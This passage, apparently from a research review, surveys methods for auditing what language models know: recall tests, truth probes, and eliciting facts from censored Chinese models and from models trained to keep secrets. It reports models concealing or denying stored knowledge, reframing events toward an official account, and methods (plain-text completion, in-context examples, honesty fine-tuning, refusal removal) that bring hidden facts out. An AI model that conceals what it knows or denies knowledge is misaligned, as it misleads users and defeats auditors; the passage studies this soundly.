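Recall also depends on whether the question contains a name. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) asked multiple-choice questions about people, first by name and then by a description based on another fact about them. For little-known actors, accuracy fell by 21 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though both could reason before answering. Using a description makes the question harder in itself, because the model must first identify the person. But people often ask this way when they don't know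 a name, and an auditor who always supplies the name would miss the resulting omissions.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

The 95–98% figure covers facts in Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Calderon and colleagues also chose facts that don't change over time and have only one right answer. The result doesn't apply to facts that people never wrote down, because the test needs a passage to cut off.

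An auditor who learns a fact from a witness or an unpublished record could write a passage that leads up to it. If the model fails to complete the passage, it may never have learned the fact, or the passage may just be unlike anything in its training text. Searching an open corpus for the fact, as Joo and colleagues did, would help show which explanation is right.

### Passages that give the answer away

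A passage of about 100 words can contain enough clues for a model to guess what comes next. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. By their test, Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages did not make the answer obvious. But a larger model may be able to use clues that a small one can't.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer to questions the models had got wrong. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Some of these corrections could be guesses, since anyone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might say Paris.

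To check, they compared the right first token with a wrong one that began the same type of answer and had about the same probability under the model. The four models in this comparison were more confident in how they continued the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Stored knowledge therefore explains part of the effect, but the preference is weak enough that guessing may also contribute.

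A similar control would work for whole passages. For a recent fact, the auditor could give the passage to a comparable model whose training ended before the fact became public. If that model also completes the passage, the answer can be inferred from the text itself.

### Facts a model knows but does not volunteer

A model can pass all four questions about a fact and still leave it out of a longer answer to a broad question. WikiProfile would still class the fact as direct recall. To find such omissions, an auditor has to take facts that the model recalls when asked directly and check whether they appear in its open-ended answers about the subject.

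Asking for long articles can also reveal content that no question would have covered. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three model families write about 1.3 million encyclopaedia articles from memory. In a random sample of the claims, sources supported 68.4%, while 30.5% could not be settled. Some of the unsettled claims may be obscure facts that the models had stored, and others may be inventions. Finding what the models left out requires comparing the articles with a reference list.

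Questions with one right answer also can't detect a model that gives one account of an event and omits another. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) presents a test for questions with several verified answers. It counts a response as complete if it includes all of them, partial if it includes only some, and failed if it includes none or adds a false one. It then calculates:

completeness = complete responses ÷ (complete responses + partial responses)

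If a model gave 30 complete, 45 partial and 25 failed responses, its completeness would be 30 ÷ 75, or 40%. A test that accepted any one of the verified answers would pass all 75 complete and partial responses.

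## Reading stored knowledge from a model's internal states

The tests so far depend on what a model writes. Researchers who have the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes before it writes anything.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called a hidden state. The model turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Earlier hidden states may hold information that has little effect on those probabilities, and researchers use probes to look for it.

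To train a probe for truth, a researcher collects questions with correct and incorrect answers and labels each answer. The researcher then runs each question and answer through the model and records the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token. A logistic regression gives each number in that list a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is correct:

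probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

Here the h's are the numbers in the hidden state. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the model. The probe is called linear because it only adds up weighted numbers. It can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed.

The last step is to test the probe on held-out questions, because a probe can learn facts from its training labels. If a label identifies B as A's spouse, for example, it can help the probe answer a test question about B's spouse.

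### What counts as hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to measure whether models store more facts than they express. They define a model's knowledge of a question relative to some way of scoring answers:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

An external score uses only the probabilities the model outputs, while an internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score averages higher than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

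One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored answers from Gemma 2 9B. For simplicity, it omits a fourth wrong answer.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 (lowest) | 0.980 | 0.465 |
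| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" scores higher than "BMW Group" and "BMW engines", but "Volvo Buses" doesn't score higher than any incorrect answer, so knowledge is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. When the model judges each proposed answer, "Volvo Buses" scores higher than two incorrect answers and ties with the third, and "Volvo" scores higher than one. A tie doesn't count, so knowledge is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all six pairs, so knowledge is 100%.

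Only the order of the probe's scores matters. The probe gave "Volvo", a correct answer, an 8% chance of being correct, so anyone who took that figure literally would have rejected it.

The full study covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and roughly 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another model grade them, and added the correct answer from their database if it had not come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions.

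The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own judgement of a proposed answer, another sign that models can recognise facts they rarely produce. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tried only three, and a better prompt might narrow the gap.

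### Answers that sampling never produces

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

If a fact is missing from 1,000 sampled answers, the model probably gives it less than 0.3% of the time. Users will hardly ever see the fact, but the model may still have stored it, so an auditor who relies on repeated sampling could easily misjudge what the model knows.

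The opposite mistake is to treat one correct answer in 1,000 as proof of knowledge. The model gave at least one correct answer for 44% of the questions, but the answer the probe ranked highest was correct for only 23.7%, compared with 21.2% for the model's single most likely answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers the probe did not choose were guesses. Adding the correct answer wherever it was missing would have raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, so about three-quarters of the possible gain over the model's most likely answer came from answers the model never wrote.

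The first token of the answer seems to be a large part of the problem. For each error made by two Llama 3.1 models, Sok and colleagues listed the first tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. In nearly three-fifths of the errors, none of these tokens could begin the correct answer. When the researchers supplied the right first token, the models corrected 40–45% of those errors. Without that help, trying many possible beginnings gained little, because the models were usually more confident in how they continued their own wrong start.

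Sampling is more useful when the model reasons before each answer. In every Gemma 3 model except the smallest, 16 attempts with reasoning produced at least one correct answer slightly more often than supplying the first token did. Sixteen attempts without reasoning did much worse. An auditor should therefore collect some samples with reasoning turned on, and ask again to check any correct answer that appears only once or twice.

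### Probes without labels

Labels are a problem when people don't know the answer or share a false belief about it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without them. It turns each question, such as whether cats are mammals, into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true. The method subtracts the average hidden state of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word, and then looks for weights that make this loss small:

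loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

On average over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any lean towards one answer, was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. Beginning the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy. The loss doesn't show which of the two groups is the true one, so the researchers chose whichever assignment scored better.

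Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss is not specific to truth. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" with certainty whenever a question has an even number of words, and "No" whenever it has an odd number. Its two probabilities would always be 1 and 0, so its loss would be zero. A probe that tracked any other yes-or-no property of the questions in this way would also have zero loss. Which property the method finds depends on what is most prominent in the hidden states.

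Their experiments showed this. The researchers added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them had learned to tell perfectly which word had been added. In another version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. The probes may not have represented her beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the last word of the text.

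*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why the method nevertheless often succeeds. The second term of the loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary most, and in carefully built pairs of statements, truth is often one of these directions. Across nine datasets, accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%, and on some it depended heavily on the probe's random starting values. The paper's reformulation has an exact solution, which removes the dependence on the starting values but not on the data. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) was an earlier attempt to remove distracting features.

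*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, covering label-free methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions and applied to hard ones. No method was reliable when another feature was more prominent than truth, when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods only partly helped. On comments from a fact-checking site, most methods detected a comment's political leaning even when the prompt asked about its accuracy.

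That result matters when looking for gaps caused by censorship or fear. The most prominent feature of a statement about a disputed event may be whose side it takes, so a label-free probe could separate official accounts from critical ones without detecting which are true. Researchers can use such a probe to decide what to check, but not to establish whether a model has stored a fact.

### What a probe may have learned instead

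Probes trained on labels can mislead too, because correct answers often differ from wrong ones in ways unrelated to stored facts. The simplest difference is in how the answers look. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to pick one of four answers to each question. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of 39 questions, where chance would give 23. A selector that used only visible features, such as the answer's length and whether it was cut off, picked a correct answer for 35. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write conclusions to logical arguments and found that ten visible features predicted correctness better than the hidden states did. To control for this, researchers can train a second classifier on the visible text alone and check whether the probe beats it.

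A probe may also track how plausible a statement sounds, a concern that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises about truth probes in general. Villuri and colleagues tested for this by asking a model whether conclusions followed from premises, then removing the premises. They measured how often the probe ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of its success came from the wording of the conclusions. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises but only 0.59 without them, so part of the signal did come from working out the argument.

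*Inside-Out* partly guards against this problem. Gekhman and colleagues took the wrong answers from the models' own output, so the probe couldn't succeed just by rejecting answers the models were unlikely to give. They also trained it mostly on questions the models could answer, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones instead of learning which questions were easy for the models.

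The probe may have learned a shortcut, preferring answers that look like database entries. The correct answers in its training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes output more erratic. This preference would also have favored the correct answers added by hand. A classifier given only the text of the answers would test this.

Probes may also use question difficulty as a shortcut. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Hidden states from a different model generally worked about as well as the model's own, because the models found roughly the same questions hard. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics. This supports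 the idea that hidden states contain some information about a model's own memory, but much less than a probe's overall accuracy suggests. The pairs in *Inside-Out* avoid this problem because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

Sometimes a model's output probabilities already contain the information that a probe would find. In the logic test, the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues used answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, and half of those answers were wrong. But it gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when the conclusion was valid, and the size of this lead alone scored 0.89 at separating valid conclusions from invalid ones. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without any probe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe scored only 0.008 higher than the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most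 of what researchers call hidden knowledge results from a badly placed cut-off.

That explanation doesn't fit *Inside-Out*. Its measure depends only on how the answers are ranked, and moving a cut-off doesn't change the ranking. The two studies also tested different things, since checking an argument whose premises are in the prompt requires little recall. Comparing the probe with the output probabilities is still worthwhile in any audit. If the output probabilities rank true statements above false ones, a better prompt or cut-off may be enough. If only the probe does, the knowledge may be hidden. If neither does, there is no sign of the knowledge. This happened when the small model had to follow a long path through a grid, and both scores stayed close to 0.5.

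### Whether a better question would work

Calderon and colleagues interpret hidden knowledge differently. A fact that seems accessible only through a model's internal states may be one that the model can recall in a context that nobody has tried yet. The gap between what a probe finds and what the model answers would then depend as much on the question as on the model.

*Inside-Out* reports results compatible with this, since the study used one wording of each question and gave the models no passage leading up to the fact. Sok and colleagues also provide some support. In their study, starting the answer with the right first token corrected some errors. For 77% of those errors in the smaller Llama model and 62% in the larger one, 16 attempts with reasoning also produced a correct answer, without information read from the hidden states. The remaining errors could involve facts that need some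 other prompt, or the first token could have led to a lucky guess.

A direct test would run the completion tasks from WikiProfile on facts whose correct answers the probe ranked first but the model never wrote. If the model completes most of the passages, Calderon and colleagues are right about those facts. If it fails, either prompts can't retrieve the knowledge or the probe was wrong.

Checking the training text would help decide between those two. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of models' knowledge rarely examine the models' training data. With an open corpus, an auditor can run the probe on facts in the corpus and on similar facts that became public after training ended. The probe should rank the right answers first no more often than chance on the later facts. If it does better, it is relying on plausibility.

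### What an auditor needs

Outsiders can probe open-weight models, including some that developers have trained to avoid political subjects, but not GPT, Claude or Gemini. *Inside-Out* tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters, partly because sampling and marking 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation. The 40% gap it found may therefore not hold for leading models.

Labelled examples have to come from the field being audited. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally fail on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports more mixed results for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every type at once did well on all of them. An auditor studying drug trials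 should therefore train a probe on known facts about other drug trials, not on facts about capital cities.

The auditor also has to suspect the fact beforehand, because probes can find only concepts that someone is already looking for (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). To check whether a model has stored the result of an unpublished trial, for instance, the auditor must already have the result from the regulator, write several equally plausible and similarly worded false versions, and see whether the probe ranks the true one first. With four false versions, the probe would rank the true one first by chance one time in five, so the auditor needs many such facts before drawing a conclusion about any group of them.

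## Drawing out knowledge a model has been trained to withhold

A probe can suggest that a model has stored a fact, but it can't elicit the fact in an answer. If the model's answers omit the fact, the auditor first has to find out whether post-training caused the omission, and then whether asking differently elicits it. Much of the research on both questions uses models from Chinese companies, because Chinese regulations restrict what these models may output and many of them have public weights.

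### Tracing an omission to post-training

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a service to the public, and to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. None of the other five refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when refusals were excluded.

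Some answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they failed to convey the key points of a correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%, while models from outside China ranged from 6% to 10%. Pan and Xu found three patterns in these answers. Some disputed the question, such as a reply that no official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, such as an account of internet regulation that left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. The rest made up facts, such as an answer that called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist. This could also be an ordinary error by a model that had learned little about him.

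The Chinese models refused less in English than in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and other models. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less in English. The two groups of models were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. Pan and Xu could not observe how the companies trained their models, and they don't claim to have shown that the regulations caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, but its academic origins could also explain this.

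*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing models before and after post-training. For Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the two versions differed most on sensitive Chinese politics. For Llama 2, they differed less on those subjects than they did on average on harmless ones. This points to Qwen's post-training as the source of the effect, though the comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

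Comparisons between languages can also mislead. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) found that DeepSeek's chat model passed five of ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese but only one in English. Ko suggests that the developers deliberately aimed official narratives at English speakers. But the Chinese questions used Taiwan's traditional characters, and text in those characters is less affected by mainland censorship, which could also explain the gap. Ko, a Taiwanese legislator, also scored the answers, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty.

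Some models show their thinking, so an auditor can compare it with the final answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The system blocked or left blank only 12 (1.9%). On another 72 (about 11%), the model's thinking contained at least one of the topic's keywords but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 unrelated topics. The keywords came from the question, so their presence in the thinking shows that the model considered the subject before leaving it out of the answer. An auditor would have to check both the thinking and the answer against a reference list to show that the model knew a particular fact and left it out.

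### From refusal to reframing

A model can stop refusing and still withhold information. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about politically sensitive people, places and events, mostly by showing them pictures. They counted refusals separately from answers that advanced the Chinese government's account, such as one that described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade. The table shows the results for four generations of Qwen models.

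| Model | Refused (%) | Advanced the official account (%) | Median length in characters, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the newest model was more open than the first. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals in the study but only 4.6% of the reframed answers.

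Changes in how Alibaba trained the models to treat politics may explain only part of the increase. The newer models are slightly larger, the last has a different design, and longer answers have more room for official phrases. Models also reframed a picture only when they seemed to recognise its subject, and newer models may recognise more subjects. The rates are probably too low, because the main AI judge caught only 44% of the answers that most human raters considered reframed. The human raters also often disagreed with one another about which answers were reframed.

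Source text seems to contribute as well. All nine models reframed more often in Chinese than in English. The combined rate rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese for the two models from outside China, and from 7.1% to 18.7% for the seven Chinese models.

Most omissions in the study did not involve reframing. About 85% of the answers lacked an expected fact or contained an error, often because the model described a picture without identifying the event it showed. Among these faulty answers, 57% of the reframed ones contained invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the rest. A missing fact on a sensitive subject is therefore weak evidence of withholding unless the answer also replaces it with something else.

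Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used contrastive prompting to distinguish withholding from a lack of knowledge. They asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign country and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi K2.6, for example, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. Its help with the Canadian petition shows that it knew how to organise one, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the refusal. Models developed in the United States showed a smaller difference, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

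The Chinese models refused more often when a request involved organising other people, even in support of the government (54% compared with 24%). But they also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone, although three of the four models could recognise that such criticism did not involve mobilising people. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the criticism instead of helping with it, those three classified it correctly 95% of the time.

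The models deflected in 23% of their answers in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. An audit that counted only refusals would miss many of these deflections. The study can't show which stage of training produced these patterns, or whether some came from filters outside the model. It also measured help with tasks, and a model that refuses to help organise a petition may still answer factual questions about one.

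### Models trained to keep a secret

To measure whether a method draws out withheld knowledge, researchers need to know what the model is withholding, so they can train it to conceal something they have chosen. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying or concealing it. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word. The second follows a coded instruction in the prompt, for example to reply in Polish, without revealing what the code means. The third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

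The training text never stated the secret word or the user's gender, so the models had to infer them. The researchers checked this by giving the models tasks that required the secret. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in the prompt.

A smaller model then served as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it from a single exchange. The most effective methods made the secret-keeping model continue a partly written conversation instead of answering a question. They revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They worked much less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word.

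The researchers also looked for the secrets in the models' internal states. The logit lens shows which words a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Both tools generally helped the auditor, but less than the continuation methods did. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its internal states may not reveal the secret then. It is better to examine them while the model performs a task that requires the withheld fact.

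Tests on planted secrets can overstate how well such tools work. In an earlier draft of the study, the training sets for the secret word and the user's gender contained no ordinary chat. This left traces of the secret throughout the models' internal states, and tools that read those states worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated text. Each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, though. Commercial models go through many stages of training, which could make withheld knowledge harder to find.

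### Testing methods on censored models

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese models as their developers had released them, rather than models with planted secrets. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests and the religious movement Falun Gong. The researchers kept 100 of the questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the test.

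To build the reference list, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and had a different model check them, which left more than 1,500 facts. For a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one fact was that he had helped draft Charter 08, a call for democratic reform.

The experiments used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The simplest method was an honesty prompt, a standing instruction to be truthful and complete. A second method put 16 examples before the question. Each example paired a question about a common misconception with a correct answer from the same model. Another method, plain text completion, had the model continue a document instead of replying as an assistant. The last method, honesty fine-tuning, trained the model on up to 5,000 conversations in which a user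 asks whether the assistant's previous answer was honest and the assistant replies truthfully.

Each model answered each question ten times. The table shows the percentage of facts that those answers stated correctly more often than they contradicted, and the percentage they contradicted more often. None of the ten answers mentioned the remaining facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: revealed | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: revealed | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
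|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Honesty prompt | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Examples in context | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Plain text completion | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

Honesty fine-tuning worked best on the smaller model, where it also raised the share of facts in a single answer from 14% to 52%, so users would notice the difference without asking ten times. On the larger model, it did little better than the honesty prompt. That prompt hardly changed what the smaller model revealed and nearly doubled its refusals, from 18% to 35%. An auditor should therefore try several methods before concluding that a model lacks a fact.

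Techniques that stop models from refusing also brought out more facts, but with one of them, the share of the smaller model's answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%.

None of the methods removed all the falsehoods. With plain text completion, the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact fell from 37% to 17% for the larger model and from 45% to 29% for the smaller one. GPT-4.1-mini's share was 4%.

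The researchers also tried two of the methods on much larger models, which were no better at withholding facts despite their greater capability. DeepSeek-R1 revealed 26% of the facts when asked normally, 87% with plain text completion and 92% with examples in context. MiniMax-M2.5 rose from 41% to 92% with text completion and 87% with examples, and Qwen3.5-397B rose from 40% to 81% and 67%.

Qwen3-32B revealed 74% of the facts with thinking on and 69% with it off, a difference within the margin of error. Thinking often helps with recall failures, so a missing fact that comes out with examples on unrelated subjects but not with thinking is more likely to be withheld than poorly recalled.

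### Honesty or a weaker habit

When Casademunt and colleagues replaced the honest examples in the prompt with random chat, the model's answers still became notably more truthful. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an earlier conversation in the prompt, whatever it contains. The researchers suggest that censorship training may have less effect in long conversations than on a single question. But when they used more than 16 examples, the method became less effective, which they did not expect and could not explain.

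Training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests and answers not designed to teach honesty, also made the models more truthful on the ten questions set aside for adjusting the methods. This suggests that some methods weaken a model's tendency to withhold information without teaching it to be honest, so a model that speaks more freely about Tiananmen after such training may be no more honest about other subjects.

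However, the training did not help when the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but used answers written by DeepSeek-V3.2, as it should have if any further training weakened the habit. A Western model had written the original answers, and the researchers think the Qwen models may have picked up some of its values. Fine-tuning on honesty data still worked better than fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the content of the honesty data probably helped too.

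### Why the facts came from the model

An elicitation method can show that a model has stored a fact only if the method doesn't supply the fact. None of the four methods used material about the censored subjects. The in-context examples were the model's own answers to other questions, and the honesty fine-tuning text came from Qwen3-32B, which is itself censored. A model can't learn when the founder of Falun Gong left China from a conversation about whether an assistant was honest, so it must have learned such facts earlier, most likely in pretraining.

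The facts also can't have come from copying a Western model. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models on honesty data written by Claude and on similar data written by Qwen models, and the Qwen data generally worked better. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suppressed a model's knowledge of biology and found that that knowledge returned after training on unrelated text.

But some of the reference facts are easy to guess. A model that has become more likely to criticise the Chinese government could guess that Charter 08 called for democratic freedoms without having learned it. To rule this out, an auditor could mix equally plausible invented claims in with the reference facts and check how often the model makes them. Specific facts, such as names and dates, are better evidence of stored knowledge.

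Plain text completion also produced notably longer text, which explains part of the improvement. But the models also contradicted a smaller share of the facts, which the extra length can't explain.

### How censored models grade their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge whether their answers were factually correct. The question and answer appeared as if another model had written the answer. The score is balanced accuracy:

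balanced accuracy = (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed) ÷ 2

Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its own untruthful answers and passed 91.7% of its truthful ones, for an average score of 86.3%. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not censored in this way, scored 91.8% on the same answers. The smaller model scored 83.2% on its own answers, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.3% on them. The smaller model caught nearly all of its untruthful answers but also flagged 29% of its truthful ones, though the 29% is uncertain because the model gave few truthful answers.

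A likely explanation is that post-training changed how the models reply to questions about these subjects without removing the knowledge needed to judge a reply. The training also may not have covered judging answers, which is a different task from giving them. Consistent with this explanation, Liu and colleagues tested models that could classify political criticism but refused to help with it.

The wording of the question affected the scores. When the researchers asked the models directly whether their last response had been inaccurate or biased, Qwen3-32B scored 75.3%. The smaller model scored 34.4%, which is worse than guessing, because it answered yes more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones. An auditor should therefore present the response to the model as someone else's.

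Self-grading is less useful for finding omissions because the models judged whether an answer was correct, and a correct answer can be incomplete. The test also excluded answers on which the measures of honesty disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Yes-or-no questions about single claims could show which facts on the reference list the model recognises, but the auditor would still need the list.

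### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe classifies an answer without generating any text, so it uses less compute than asking a model to grade the answer. Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on 306 pairs of conversations, none of which concerned Chinese politics. Both conversations in each pair contained the same true statement, but one began with an instruction to be accurate and the other with an instruction to give false information. On Qwen3-32B's answers, the probe scored 71.3%, well below the 86.3% the model scored when grading its own answers. On the smaller model's answers, the probe scored 82.7%, about the same as self-grading.

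The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but that conclusion is less secure than the scores suggest. In a test with common misconceptions, the probes ranked a true answer above a false one only 61% of the time for the larger model and 53% for the smaller, where guessing would give 50%. The probes may have learned to detect when a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than when a statement is false.

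Sparse autoencoders did worse on censored models than on models with planted secrets. Casademunt and colleagues looked for features that revealed information about the sensitive subjects beyond what was already in the text. A few seemed to, but most only reflected the words being processed. The researchers found no good evidence that sparse autoencoders could bring out withheld facts, though they don't rule out that the tool could do so in future models.

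A related tool has found signs of the censorship itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internal features of two different models. The method identified a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3. Finding such a feature is easier than finding a withheld fact. An auditor could use it to decide which subjects to investigate, but not to recover the withheld facts, such as what happened at Tiananmen.

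### Facts that no method brings out

Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that suited their methods. In selecting them, they gave refusals a middling score and falsehoods a low one, which favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it always refused. They also preferred questions that the model sometimes answered truthfully, which is why simply asking the questions repeatedly already drew out 69% of the facts. The results may not apply to facts that a model never states when asked normally. If a model always refuses a question, the researchers expect that removing the refusal would be most of what is needed to draw out the answer.

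The auditor also knew what was missing, because GPT-4.1-mini answered questions about these subjects and its answers could supply a reference list. A list built from models' answers would still lack any fact that every model withholds. Even after honesty fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model contradicted a fifth of the facts, so an auditor without a reference list would have to separate its true claims from its false ones. Self-grading can help, but the auditor would still have to check important claims against a source outside the model.

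After honesty fine-tuning, the smaller model neither stated nor contradicted 6.6% of the facts in any of its ten answers. It may never have learned these facts, or it may still be withholding them. The auditor would need the completion tests and corpus searches described earlier to tell which.

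## What fine-tuning repairs and what it entrenches

Honesty fine-tuning got the Qwen models to state facts they had already learned, but it could not teach them new ones. To repair an omission, a developer therefore has to know its cause, because training that suits one cause can do harm when the cause is different.

### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

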